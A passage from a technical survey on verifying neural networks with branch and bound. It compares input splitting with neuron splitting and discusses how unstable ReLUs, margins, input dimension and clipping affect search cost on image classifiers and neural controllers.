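- **To change only the margin**, keep the network, the image and the radius, and vary the threshold *b* that the last neuron subtracts. All the hidden bounds stay the same, so *U* and the triangles do too, and the true minimum moves by exactly the change in *b*.
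- **To change only the error**, increase the radius and adjust *b* each time so that the true minimum stays where it was. This requires the exact minimum at every radius, so it is practical only on small networks.

Raising the radius at a constant margin still changes both the number of unstable neurons and the height of their triangles. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) describes artificial networks that can also separate the two. In a simple case, each pair of neurons computes *w*·*x* + *m* and −*w*·*x* + *m*. The network takes the larger ReLU output from each pair and returns the smallest of these. One neuron of each pair is always at least *m*, so the output never falls below *m*, however large the ball is. If the ball is centred at zero, both neurons in a pair are unstable once ε‖*w*‖₁ exceeds *m*. Adding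 pairs then raises *U* without changing the radius or the margin.

Troxell and colleagues also generate queries with almost no margin. They use a mixed-integer program to compute the exact distance to the nearest counterexample and set the radius just below it.

For trained networks, the best evidence about unstable neurons comes from Xiao and colleagues, who ran the mixed-integer verifier on a series of MNIST networks of the same size, with the radius fixed at 0.1. They measured the average search time, excluding the time spent computing the initial bounds.

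| Training | Unstable neurons | Images proved | Average time | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 1,518 | 19.00% | 2,970 s | 3,600 s |
| Plus an l1 penalty on the weights | 505 | 82.17% | 22.0 s | 120 s |
| Plus removal of small weights and rarely switching ReLUs | 278 | 91.58% | 6.4 s | 120 s |
| Plus RS loss | 101 | 94.33% | 0.49 s | 120 s |

Part of the gain in the middle rows comes from sparser weights, which make each linear program smaller. The last step is a cleaner comparison because the networks with and without RS loss had almost the same accuracy under a gradient attack, 95.13% and 95.12%. The number of robust images was therefore probably similar, yet the search was 13 times faster with RS loss. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, the network with RS loss was less robust, with 26.78% accuracy under attack compared with 31.28%, but the verifier proved 20.27%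 of the images robust on it and only 7.09% on the other. A larger typical margin is unlikely to explain this, although neither experiment measured margins directly.

There is also some evidence that the margin affects the search when *U* stays about the same. In the mixed-integer study, two MNIST networks averaged 298 and 312 unstable neurons at a radius of 0.1. On the network with 312, the initial bounds ruled out 6.9 of the nine wrong labels and the search needed 8 subproblems, on average. On the network with 298, the bounds ruled out none, the search averaged 4,641 subproblems, and 16% of the images reached the 1,200-second limit. This comparison is only suggestive, because the number of labels ruled out depends on how tight the bounds are as well as on the true margins, and the two networks have very different sizes.

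Changing the confidence threshold is another way to vary the margin at a fixed radius. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, a higher threshold excludes inputs on which the network is unsure, which are those with small margins. On ACAS Xu at a radius of 0.001, one version of the property took 182 seconds at a threshold of 0.99 and 6,742 seconds at 0.7, and it timed out at 0.6. Some of the reduction in time comes from having less of the input space to check at higher thresholds. Consistent with the effect of margin, Bunel and colleagues found that narrowly true properties take longer to verify.

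### What averages leave out

Averages over solved queries understate how fast verification time grows with the radius, because the hardest queries time out at larger radii and the average then covers only the easier images.

On the small TRADES network at a radius of 0.3, the verifier proved 29.4% of the images robust. Queries took 81.1 seconds on average, or 91.5 seconds excluding those that ended in a counterexample. If finding counterexamples took almost no time, about 59% of the queries timed out and the successful proofs averaged about 34 seconds. Leaving out the timeouts would therefore lower the average from 91.5 to about 34 seconds. Even 91.5 seconds is an underestimate, because it counts each unfinished search as 120 seconds when the full search could take hours or years.

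A verifier's average running time depends on which failures are counted. König averages over the queries that at least one verifier solved and counts a tool's own failures as 3,600 seconds. For α,β-CROWN on the MNIST ReLU networks at a radius of 0.012, this gives 96 seconds. Nearly all of that comes from the 61 of 2,308 queries that α,β-CROWN failed to solve. The 2,247 it solved took about a second each. The average leaves out another 192 queries that none of the three graphics-processor verifiers solved. Counting those as 3,600 seconds would raise it to about 365 seconds.

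The median time is more reliable than the average because the time limit does not affect it as long as more than half of the queries finish. But the median can hide hard cases. On one adversarially trained MNIST network in the mixed-integer study, the median image needed no splits, while the average was 750 subproblems and the hardest 1% of images needed more than 20,000 each. A sweep is easiest to interpret when it uses the same images throughout and reports the share of queries solved at each radius alongside the times.

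## How dimension and radius act together

A radius of 0.1 leaves far more neurons unstable in a network with 784 inputs than in one with five. The number of inputs and the radius therefore have to be considered together when counting unstable neurons and estimating the size of the search.

### Instability at a fixed radius

A first-layer neuron becomes unstable when ε‖*w*‖₁ exceeds |*z₀*|, the size of its pre-activation at the centre. If every weight has size 1/√*d*, so that the weight vector has length 1 for any number of inputs, then ‖*w*‖₁ = √*d* and the pre-activation can move by up to ε√*d* in either direction. If the neurons' pre-activations at the centre also follow a standard normal distribution, the share of unstable neurons is the probability that a standard normal number lies within ε√*d* of zero.

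| Inputs (*d*) | Radius | ε√*d* | Unstable first-layer neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.22 | 18% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 68% |
| 784 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 99.5% |
| 784 | 0.008 | 0.22 | 18% |
| 3,072 | 2/255 | 0.43 | 34% |

Only the product ε√*d* matters here, so quadrupling the number of inputs has the same effect as doubling the radius. Letting each of 784 pixels change by 0.008, about two grey levels out of 255, makes as many neurons unstable as letting each of five inputs change by 0.1.

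For a weight vector of length 1, the sum of the weights' absolute values ranges from 1, when only one weight is nonzero, to √*d* in the worst case, when all weights have equal size. Independent normal weights give about 0.8√*d*. The square root applies only to comparisons between networks of different input sizes, because each weight shrinks as the number of inputs grows. Within one network the weights are fixed, so if a query lets *k* of the *d* inputs vary, the pre-activation can move by ε*k*/√*d* with equal weights, which is proportional to *k*.

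The effect is weaker in the first layer of a convolutional network, where each neuron takes input from only a small patch. A neuron with a 3-by-3 patch in three colours has 27 inputs. Under the same assumptions, a radius of 2/255 makes only about 3% of such neurons unstable, compared with 34% of neurons that take input from the whole image. The effect builds up with depth, because neurons in a second layer of the same kind depend on 5-by-5 patches and neurons near the output depend on most of the image. The layer counts that Xiao and colleagues obtained with linear programs on an MNIST network fit this pattern. At a radius of 0.1, about 2% of the neurons were unstable in the first layer, 12% in the second and 32% in the third, though accumulating relaxation error also contributes to that rise. The normal model predicts 31% for a 4-by-4 patch, far above the first-layer figure, partly because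 Xiao and colleagues had trained the network to keep its neurons stable.

### The same effect on the margin

With more inputs, a smaller ε is also enough to use up the margin. Near the centre of the ball, the output can fall by about ε times the l1 norm of its gradient, and that norm tends to grow with *d* too. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) proved this for networks with standard random initial weights in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Initialisation usually gives each weight a variance inversely proportional to its neuron's number of inputs. As a result, the l2 norm of the output's gradient doesn't depend on *d*. Each coordinate of the gradient shrinks like 1/√*d*, so the absolute values of all *d* coordinates sum to a value proportional to √*d*. The result covers stacks of convolutional and fully connected ReLU layers, but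 not networks with residual connections.

The theorem applies to untrained networks, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested trained ones. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size. After ordinary training, the l1 norm of the gradient still grew in proportion to √*d*, and attacks of a fixed radius succeeded more often on larger images. Accuracy on unperturbed images did not depend on image size.

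A network does not have to behave this way on enlarged images. If its first step averages each block of copied pixels, its gradient spreads evenly over the copies and the l1 norm stays the same as on the small image. Strong adversarial training came close to this. As the training grew stronger, the dependence on *d* weakened until it disappeared, and the trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability became the same at all four sizes. Accuracy began to fall at about the training strength where the dependence disappeared.

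Other researchers attribute adversarial vulnerability to the data. Some theorems predict that attacks are unavoidable when *d* is large, because most images would lie close to a decision boundary for any classifier. These theorems assume that the images of each class are spread smoothly over the whole cube of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found that real images break this assumption. They enclosed each class in the smallest box aligned with the directions in which its images vary, and the volume of that box shrank at least exponentially as resolution rose. The theorems therefore give no useful bound for these images.

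Attacks still became easier at larger sizes when Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoided the artificial copying by shrinking photographs to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. They trained 192 networks on three sets of images. For the most robust network at each size, the mean squared change per pixel needed to fool it on 90% of images fell by a factor of about 6 on one set and more than 20 on another between the smallest and largest sizes. If the gradient's length were independent of *d*, an attacker would need the same straight-line distance at every size. Spread over 39 times as many pixels, that distance would give a mean squared change 39 times smaller. The reduction was less than this for the most robust networks, but more than 130-fold for an undefended ResNet-50 on a set of AI-generated images. The square root is therefore a rough guide to the size of the effect in trained networks.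 Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies in high-dimensional geometry, the images or the architecture.

### An idealised cost model

Suppose one pass of bound propagation proves the property on any box of radius *r* or less and fails on anything wider. To cover a ball of radius ε, input splitting has to divide each coordinate's range into ε/*r* parts, which gives

(ε/*r*)^*d* boxes.

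When ε is four times *r*, that is 1,024 boxes for five inputs, about 17 million for 12, and about 10^472 for 784. Neuron splitting produces at most 2^*U* cases, where *U* depends on ε. The two counts are equal when

*U* = *d* × log₂(ε/*r*).

The right-hand side is the number of halvings on each branch of the input search, and *U* is the greatest number of neuron splits on a branch. Input splitting has the lower worst case when *U* is larger than the number of halvings. If ε is four times *r*, this requires more than 10 unstable neurons for a network with five inputs and more than 1,568 for one with 784 inputs.

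*U* also depends on *d*, so the crossover shifts as either quantity changes. The next table applies the normal model to a single layer of 1,000 neurons, with *r* fixed at 0.025.

| Inputs (*d*) | *U*, ε = 0.1 | Halvings per branch, ε = 0.1 | *U*, ε = 0.2 | Halvings per branch, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 177 | 10 | 345 | 15 |
| 12 | 271 | 24 | 512 | 36 |
| 100 | 683 | 200 | 954 | 300 |
| 400 | 954 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
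| 784 | 995 | 1,568 | 1,000 | 2,352 |

Doubling the radius adds one halving per coordinate, or *d* in all. It also nearly doubles *U* while few neurons are unstable, but *U* can't exceed 1,000. With five inputs, a larger radius therefore widens the advantage of input splitting. With several hundred inputs, it shrinks or reverses that advantage, and the crossover falls from about 490 inputs at a radius of 0.1 to about 330 at 0.2.

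Holding *r* fixed underestimates the number of boxes that input splitting needs at high dimension. For a first-layer neuron with a centre value of zero, the triangle's height is ε√*d*/2, so keeping the error below a given margin requires *r* to shrink in proportion to 1/√*d*. If ε is four times *r* with five inputs, the same ε is about 50 times *r* with 784 inputs, and the number of boxes at 784 inputs is about 10^1,333 instead of the 10^472 obtained with *r* fixed.

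### What pruning does to both counts

No verifier could finish a search near these upper limits on an image. On the MNIST network that Xiao and colleagues trained only with adversarial examples, the limit for neuron splitting was 2^1,518 cases, yet their verifier verified 19% of the images. The crossover formula is useful for comparing real searches only if it uses the number of splits a branch needs after pruning.

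Pruning removes two kinds of case from neuron splitting. The first is combinations of neuron states that no input produces. With five inputs and the 177 unstable neurons in the table's first row, the neurons' boundaries cut the ball into at most 1.4 billion pieces, so nearly all of the 2^177 combinations are empty. The second is cases that can be verified without further splitting because of the margin. In the earlier example with 100 unstable neurons and a margin that offsets 80 of them, each branch needs 20 splits. Input splitting with ε four times *r* needs the same number of halvings for ten inputs, so pruning moves the crossover from 50 inputs to ten.

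Input splitting needs fewer bound computations when the property is tight in only one part of the ball. In the best case, each halving proves the property on one half and leaves the other open. Five inputs would then need ten halvings and 21 bound computations, compared with 2,047 for a full search, and 784 inputs would need 3,137. The best case is plausible for five inputs, but on an image the two halves are almost as wide as the box they came from. The half away from the difficult corner therefore usually still has a negative bound, and the verifier has to split it again.

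The count (ε/*r*)^*d* also assumes that a box must shrink in every direction. If the proof depends only on the box's total width, summed over its coordinates, a ball slightly wider than *r* needs fewer halvings. If the ball is 10% too wide, the verifier has to remove about 9% of the total width. With five inputs, halving one coordinate removes 10%, so two boxes complete the proof. With 784 inputs, the verifier has to halve 143 coordinates on every branch, which makes about 10^43 boxes. At high dimension, input splitting can therefore verify only slightly larger radii than the first bound can.

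The time per subproblem matters much less than the number of splits per branch. If bounding a box takes ten times as long as bounding a neuron case, input splitting makes up for it with only about 3.3 fewer splits per branch.

### How many linear pieces a ball meets

The model's *r* is an assumption and depends on the verifier's bounds, but the number of linear pieces that the ball meets is the same for any verifier. If the ball meets only one piece, the first bound is exact and no search is needed.

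Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that in a network with random weights, the average number of linear pieces along a line segment is proportional to the segment's length times the number of neurons, regardless of depth. A segment from the centre of an l-infinity ball to a corner has length ε√*d*, the same product as in the normal model. At a radius of 0.1, this length is 0.22 for five inputs and 2.8 for 784. The proportionality breaks down on long segments, since in the experiments an infinite line crossed only about as many pieces as the network had neurons.

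The same paper measures how far typical inputs are from the edge of their piece. For fully connected networks trained on MNIST, the average straight-line distance was between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of neurons, both before and during training. If this held for a network with 4,804 neurons, the nearest edge would be at most about 0.0003 away on average. A ball with a radius of 0.1, about 300 times that distance, would therefore meet many pieces.

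In a ball of *d* dimensions, Hanin and Rolnick count pieces by their corners. Every piece inside the cube has at least one corner. That corner is either a corner of the cube or a point where the boundaries of *k* neurons meet a *k*-dimensional face of the cube. The expected number of such points on a face is at most C(*N*, *k*)(2ε*T*)^*k*, where *N* is the number of neurons and *T* is a constant that depends on the network's gradients and biases. There are C(*d*, *k*)2^(*d* − *k*) faces of dimension *k*, and at most 2^*k* pieces touch each point. The average number of pieces is therefore at most

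2^*d* × the sum, over *k* from 0 to *d*, of C(*d*, *k*) C(*N*, *k*) (2ε*T*)^*k*.

Doubling the radius multiplies the bound by a larger factor when the radius is already large. For five inputs, 300 neurons and *T* = 1, the factor is 11 when the radius goes from 0.01 to 0.02, and 26 when it goes from 0.1 to 0.2. For large balls, the last term of the bound dominates and the factor approaches 2^5 = 32, which is also the factor for the number of boxes in the cost model. The number of pieces in a wide region on few inputs therefore grows like the radius to the power *d*.

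For images, the bound is of little use. It is always at least 2^*d*, because it allows a separate piece for each corner of the cube, even though a small enough ball meets only one piece. The simpler formula in the main theorem, which multiplies the cube's volume by (*TN*)^*d*/*d*!, can instead be far too low. For 784 inputs, 4,804 neurons and *T* = 1, it gives about 10^408 pieces at a radius of 0.1 but 10^-376 at 0.01, although any ball must meet at least one. The theorem covers only cubes above a certain size, and small image balls can fall below it.

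### An experiment that varies both

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varies the radius and the number of free inputs in separate experiments. The property verified is global robustness, which here means that any two inputs in a box that differ by at most ε in each coordinate must give outputs that differ by at most δ. The verifier must handle two copies of the network, which doubles the number of free quantities.

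Their tool, SABRE, splits on the sign of the difference between a neuron's pre-activations in the two copies. This doesn't fix the neuron's own state, so the method is not complete. They compared it with two versions that split ordinary neurons. All three begin with RaVeN, a verifier that doesn't split, and the counts below include only queries that RaVeN failed to prove.

The first experiment used a convolutional CIFAR-10 classifier with 4,862 neurons.

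| ε | Time limit | Ordinary neurons, standard score | Ordinary neurons, score that includes differences | SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 1,800 s | 16 solved | 16 solved | 5 solved |
| 2/256 | 3,600 s | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| 3/256 | 7,200 s | 4 | 4 | 8 |

Ordinary neuron splitting solved a quarter as many queries at the largest ε as at the smallest, although it had four times as long. Fukuda and colleagues also widened the box around each image, keeping its radius at two, three or four times ε, so the decline isn't due to ε alone. SABRE did worst at the smallest ε and best at the largest. Fukuda and colleagues attribute this to the range of the differences, which grows with ε, so that splitting on a difference can remove more error.

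In the second experiment, they took 45 queries and let a random 12.5%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the input coordinates vary.

| Share of inputs free | Unstable ReLUs, of 2,068 | Solved, ordinary neurons (standard score) | Solved, SABRE | Subproblems per solved query, ordinary neurons (standard score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 17.2 | 39 | 41 | 31.6 |
| 25% | 36.0 | 28 | 40 | 125.6 |
| 50% | 83.4 | 20 | 35 | 164.8 |
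| 100% | 406.2 | 15 | 24 | 144.4 |

The 2,068 ReLUs are twice the 1,034 neurons in the study's fully connected MNIST network, which is consistent with counting two copies of the network. Doubling the share of free inputs from 12.5% to 25% about doubled the number of unstable neurons, as the rule for freeing inputs within one network predicts. The last doubling of the share multiplied the number of unstable neurons by almost five, probably because unstable neurons in the early layers loosen the bounds on later ones, but the study doesn't give counts by layer. The average number of subproblems excludes failed queries, which probably explains why it falls in the last row.

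All the methods split neurons, so the second experiment is direct evidence that neuron splitting also performs worse as the free dimension grows. It doesn't test input splitting, and neither experiment varied ε and the share of free inputs together. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) varies both, but for attacks instead of proofs. It confines the perturbation to a subspace of the image space and treats the dimension of that subspace, not the image size, as the quantity that matters.

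### ACAS Xu and images in the model

If each of the five ACAS Xu inputs is rescaled to a range of length 1, a query that covers the whole flight envelope has a radius of 0.5. The product ε√*d* is then 1.12, and under the normal model 74% of first-layer neurons are unstable, compared with 34% for a CIFAR-10 image at a radius of 2/255. Although ACAS Xu queries can have a larger share of unstable neurons than image queries, they are usually easier to verify by input splitting because each branch needs few halvings.

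Even if a single ACAS Xu query had needed all 7.2 million subproblems that Zhou and colleagues counted, about half of them, or 3.6 million, would be final boxes. Cutting each of the five inputs into about 20 parts gives roughly that many boxes and takes about 22 halvings per branch. Up to 300 neurons could be unstable, but the low input dimension rules out most combinations of their states.

Global robustness on ACAS Xu is a severe test of neuron splitting on wide boxes. Fukuda and colleagues used the full operating ranges from the original benchmark, with ε = 0.1 and a limit of 420 seconds. Of 230 queries, RaVeN proved 42 without splitting. Ordinary neuron splitting proved another 12 or 9, depending on the score used. SABRE proved 67 beyond RaVeN's 42, which left 121 queries, more than half, unsolved. The study didn't try input splitting, which would have to divide ten free quantities, five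 with a wide range and five limited to 0.1 in either direction.

Cutting every pixel's range in an MNIST image into 20 parts would take about 3,400 halvings per branch. Neuron splitting needs at most 1,518 splits on the adversarially trained network at a radius of 0.1, and at most 101 on the network trained with RS loss. Pruning makes these numbers much smaller.

Either split can finish quickly when there are few free inputs and the box is narrow, as in the fourth ACAS Xu property, but neither can when there are many inputs and the ball is wide. For example, α,β-CROWN verified none of the images at a radius of 0.3 on the large MNIST network that Liu and colleagues trained with TRADES.

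## Verifiers that choose between the two splits or combine them

For most verifiers, developers or users choose between input splitting and neuron splitting before the search starts, usually for a whole benchmark at once. For example, α,β-CROWN's configuration selects input splitting for ACAS Xu and neuron splitting for image classifiers. Zhou and colleagues also ran it with input splitting on two other competition benchmarks, lsnc (neural controllers) and nn4sys (networks used inside computer systems).

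*Closing the Loop* summarises k-FSB, the rule α,β-CROWN uses by default when it splits neurons. The verifier shortlists *k* neurons using BaBSR's one-pass score, computes the bound that would result from splitting each one, and splits the neuron that improves the bound most. Increasing *k* catches more of BaBSR's mistakes but makes each decision slower.

The simplest automatic rule is a cutoff, such as splitting inputs whenever fewer than ten are free, but the best cutoff depends on the network. Neuron splitting did better on some TwinStream networks with only five or ten inputs, and in the cost model the crossover moved with the number of unstable neurons. A more flexible rule estimates how much each possible split would gain on the current subproblem.

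### Scoring inputs and neurons on one scale

*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) gives such a rule. The tool takes a target set of outputs and approximates the set of inputs that lead there, from inside and from outside, rather than proving one property. It splits the problem wherever the two approximations are far apart.

The networks use Bernstein polynomials as activation functions instead of ReLUs. Each neuron applies its own polynomial, of degree 9 in the trained networks, with coefficients learned in training. In Bernstein form, the polynomial's value at any point is a weighted average of its coefficients, so it lies between the smallest and largest coefficients. If the neuron's range shrinks, a short calculation gives new coefficients that follow the curve more closely.

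The relaxation consists of two parallel lines, one above the curve and one below, both with the slope of the chord joining the curve's ends. The vertical distance between the lines is at most a constant times the square of the range's length, so halving a neuron's range divides the error by about four. Splitting a ReLU at zero removes all of its error in both resulting subproblems. No finite number of splits does that for a curved activation, so networks with curved activations have no limit like 2^*U* on the size of the search.

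Because the lines are parallel, the tool's upper and lower bounds on the output have the same coefficients and differ by a constant. That constant is a sum with one term θ for each neuron. Each θ is the distance between the neuron's two lines times the size of the neuron's coefficient in the output bound, so it is exactly the part of the gap that the neuron causes. The tool scores the possible splits as follows.

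- **Splitting a neuron** at the middle of its range removes about three quarters of its own term, so the score is 0.75θ.
- **Halving an input** narrows the range of every neuron that depends on it. If the input accounts for a share *S* of a neuron's range, the range shrinks by the factor 1 − *S*/2 and the error by the square of that factor. The score is the sum of θ(1 − (1 − *S*/2)²) over all neurons.

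In the first layer, *S* is the input's term |*wᵢ*|*Rᵢ* divided by the sum of these terms over all inputs, as in the earlier calculation for one halving. In later layers, it is a weighted average of the shares in the previous layer. For each neuron, the inputs' shares add up to 1, so a typical share is about 1/*d*.

If every share is 1/*d*, halving one input removes 1/*d* − 1/(4*d*²) of the gap. Splitting a neuron removes more of the gap only if that neuron alone causes a larger fraction of it than the last column shows.

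| Free inputs | Gap removed by halving one | A neuron split wins if one neuron causes more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 100% (never) |
| 5 | 19% | 25% |
| 17 | 5.8% | 7.7% |
| 784 | 0.13% | 0.17% |

When a network has one input, halving that input's range has the same effect on every neuron that a neuron split has on one. With 784 inputs, splitting almost any neuron that stands out ranks above splitting the best pixel. If *N* neurons contributed equally, the rule would choose an input split whenever *N* exceeded about three quarters of the input dimension *d*. The rule thus compares the number of inputs with the number of neurons that matter, and it has no setting that depends on *d*.

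The comparison favours input splits because the input score includes every neuron in the network, while the neuron score counts only the neuron's own error. Splitting a neuron also tightens the bounds on later neurons, an indirect effect that Henriksen and Lomuscio tried to estimate.

When the tool chooses to split on neurons rather than inputs, it often restricts several neurons together. Random inputs rarely bring a neuron close to the ends of its computed range. The tool draws 4,096 random points and finds the band within four standard deviations of each neuron's average. A neuron is eligible if its band is less than half as wide as its range, which is possible for a first-layer neuron only with more than 21 inputs. Restricting *p* eligible neurons to their bands produces at most 2*p* + 1 parts: one where all of them are in their bands, and two thin tails for each neuron.

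This suits the task of approximating a region by volume, because each tail holds only about 0.003% of the part it came from. But a verifier that must prove a property for every input can't ignore the tails. A linear lower bound reaches its minimum at a corner of the box, and neurons take extreme values at corners, so the tails may be the hardest part to verify.

The experiments agree with the 1/*d* estimate. One case study used HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose state consists of 17 numbers. Albool and Shoukry merged its controller with a linear approximation of its motion over up to 20 time steps, which gave networks of up to 40 layers and 3,360 units. Across 200 runs, 99.6% of the splits were input splits.

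On the image classifiers, BernBRS certified more inputs than a method that only partitions the input region, when both were given about the same time. The set of inputs to be certified filled about half of each box. The input-partitioning method made a median of 4,095 splits and certified none of that set in any of 108 runs. BernBRS made about 400 splits and certified between 2% and 85% of the set, depending on the network and the radius, with the lowest figures on wide networks. Not all of this difference comes from the choice of split, because BernBRS also works backwards from the target to narrow the neurons' ranges.

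### Splitting inside a control loop

A controller repeatedly reads the state of a system and chooses an action, which leads to a new state. The system must usually reach a goal and avoid unsafe states over some number of steps. *Closing the Loop* describes a verifier, CLIPPER, that writes all the steps out as one long computation, whose only inputs are the starting state and any disturbances. Curved terms in the equations of motion, such as speed times the cosine of the heading, also need relaxations, so they add error as well as the neurons.

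At any time step, CLIPPER can either fix an unstable neuron in the controller or halve the range of one state coordinate. Halving a coordinate's range at the first step is ordinary input splitting. At a later step, it restricts an intermediate state, which tightens every later term that uses the coordinate. To choose a split, CLIPPER runs one backward pass to compute the rate at which the output bound changes with each neuron and each state coordinate, then takes the split with the largest rate.

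CLIPPER solved 10 of the 12 test problems from the 2025 ARCH-COMP competition for neural control systems, and the next best tool, CORA, solved eight. CLIPPER proved six of the eight requirements that hold and computed the set of reachable states for the four that fail. It never chose a neuron split. The controllers are small, and most of the error came from the equations of motion. On a model of a car with a 500-neuron controller, only seven neurons were unstable in the first pass. The results are therefore a poor test of whether combining the two splits helps.

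They do show a gain from splitting later states. On two of the problems, with a budget of 96 parts, the computed set of final states was 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller than when only the starting state was split, and the computation took 25% and 15% longer.

A harder test used an image-based emergency-braking system. A generator produces each image from the distance to the obstacle and four latent values, which change at every step. Earlier work had divided distance and speed into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these, partly with an argument about braking that needs no analysis of the network. Over ten steps, the system has 42 free variables, two for the state and 40 latent values, although each latent value varies by at most 0.01 either way.

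*Closing the Loop* predicts that the remaining cells will need neuron splits, but its score did not select any here either. One possible reason is that the score measures only how sensitive the bound is to each neuron or coordinate. BernBRS multiplies that sensitivity by the size of the error that the split would reduce.

### Shrinking the box with linear constraints

A verifier can also gain some of the benefit of one split while using the other. Neuron splits and output bounds both produce linear constraints on the input, and Zhou and colleagues use these constraints to cut away parts of the box, which they call clipping.

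With input splitting, the constraint comes from a bound that failed to prove the property. Suppose bound propagation shows that *f*(*x*) ≥ *A*·*x* + *c* on a box, but the minimum of the right-hand side is negative. The property still holds wherever *A*·*x* + *c* is positive, so the verifier only has to search the rest of the box.

For the two-neuron network from earlier, *f*(*x*) = 5.5 − ReLU(*x₁* + *x₂*) − ReLU(*x₁* − *x₂*) on [−2, 2]², the triangle relaxation gives *f*(*x*) ≥ 1.5 − *x₁*, whose minimum is −0.5. Only inputs with *x₁* ≥ 1.5 remain unverified, so the verifier can shrink the range of *x₁* from [−2, 2] to [1.5, 2]. On this narrower box, both pre-activations range over [−0.5, 4] and the new lower bound is about 1.06, which completes the proof. This takes two bound computations and no split, whereas halving *x₁* takes three and splitting neurons takes five.

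The verifier replaces the remaining region, which is generally not a box, with the smallest box that contains it. To find how large *xᵢ* can be under a constraint *A*·*x* + *c* ≤ 0 with *Aᵢ* > 0, it sets every other coordinate to the end of its range that allows the largest *xᵢ*, then solves for *xᵢ*. The calculation takes time proportional to the number of inputs. Zhou and colleagues apply it after halving a box, so that both halves use the constraint from their parent. In the example, the verifier would discard the half where *x₁* is negative without computing bounds for it.

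A neuron split itself supplies the linear constraint, so neuron splits can shrink the input box even on a network that is too large for input splitting.

The number of inputs, *d*, also limits this. If every coordinate has the same range and the same weight in the constraint, a side of the box gets shorter only when the constraint allows less than 1/*d* of the constraint function's full range. This threshold is 20% for five inputs and about 0.13% for 784. At or above it, the remaining coordinates can compensate, as in the earlier example where the constraint *s* ≥ 0 left the box unchanged.

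Zhou and colleagues therefore add a slower method, complete clipping, which leaves the box unchanged and applies the constraints directly to the bounds of selected hidden neurons. It uses BaBSR's score to select the neurons that seem to matter most, and computes their bounds with the multiplier search described earlier for the output bound. One round takes 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor, while the commercial solver Gurobi, limited to ten iterations, took 2.47 seconds for a similarly accurate answer.

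The next table gives the results for the three benchmarks with input splitting. The middle figures are for box clipping alone, and the last ones are for box clipping plus complete clipping.

| Benchmark | Subproblems: none | Box | Box and neurons | Time: none | Box | Box and neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 7.15 million | 2.56 million | 1.53 million | 281 s | 150 s | 169 s |
| lsnc | 142.3 million | 66.4 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 98 s | 84 s |
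| nn4sys | 4.44 million | 2.30 million | 2.14 million | 1,581 s | 1,166 s | 2,846 s |

Clipping added one proof on ACAS Xu, 139 instead of 138, and none on lsnc or nn4sys. Its main effect was on the size of the search, which shrank much more than the running time. On lsnc, complete clipping left about one twenty-seventh of the subproblems, but each took about 20 times as long, so the total time fell by only about a quarter. On nn4sys, the number of subproblems halved but the time for each nearly quadrupled, so the verifier was slower than without clipping.

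With neuron splitting on image classifiers, clipping modestly increased the number of proofs. On the 2024 competition's CIFAR-100 benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 126 properties with clipping and 119 without, out of at most 168 that could be true. On TinyImageNet, it proved 140 with clipping and 135 without, out of at most 157. On a small vision transformer with 3,072 inputs, clipping cut the average time from 22.0 to 10.8 seconds and reduced the number of subproblems by nearly 45%.

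### Lyapunov stability and the reach of input splitting

The longest searches in these studies come from Lyapunov proofs, which show that a controlled system settles at a resting point. The Lyapunov function *V* must be zero at that point and positive everywhere else, and it is often a neural network itself. The verifier checks whether *V* falls at every step across a box of states. In Li and colleagues' introductory example, the state has two coordinates, each between −2 and 2.

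Such queries have few inputs, but each input varies over a wide range, unlike in the small ball around an image. The margin shrinks to zero towards the resting point, so the verifier must use very small boxes there. In the harder tasks, the region is the part of a large box where *V* is below a chosen level, and the verifier must also prove that the system can't leave it.

Zhou and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN with and without clipping on a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, which engineers usually describe by six numbers: two coordinates of position, a tilt angle, and their rates of change. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN had not finished after three days. Box clipping took about 58 hours and 2.63 billion subproblems, while complete clipping took about 22 hours and 1.11 billion. On a version with a larger region, only complete clipping finished within three days, after about 29 hours.

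If about half of the 1.11 billion subproblems were final boxes, there would be enough of them to cut each of six coordinates into about 29 parts, but each of 12 coordinates into only about five.

The run processed about 14,000 subproblems per second. At that rate, a verifier could halve the ranges of 30 coordinates once each on every branch within three days, or those of 19 coordinates within the competition's limit of 116 seconds. Hardware ten times as fast would add only about three coordinates. With more than about 30 coordinates free to vary, input splitting can succeed only if most branches end before the verifier has halved every range once.

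The starting boxes in *Closing the Loop* show that tasks well below this limit can still fail. CLIPPER's results on five of them were:

| Task | State coordinates | Free at the start | Widths of the free ranges | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 6 | 4 | 20, 0.2, 1 and 0.2 | 50 | proved in 0.5 s |
| Car driving to a goal | 4 | 4 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.01 | 50 | proved in 79 s |
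| Airplane | 12 | 6 | 1 each | 20 | reachable set computed in 15 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 6 | 0.8 each | 50 | not solved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 4 | 36, 36, 0.56 and 0.56 | 40 | not solved |

The docking task has only four free quantities and linear equations of motion, but its starting box is wide, and none of the six tools in the comparison solved it. The quadrotor and airplane tasks have the same number of free quantities, with ranges of similar width, but the quadrotor task runs for two and a half times as many steps. Each step adds another copy of the controller and the equations of motion to the computation the verifier must bound.
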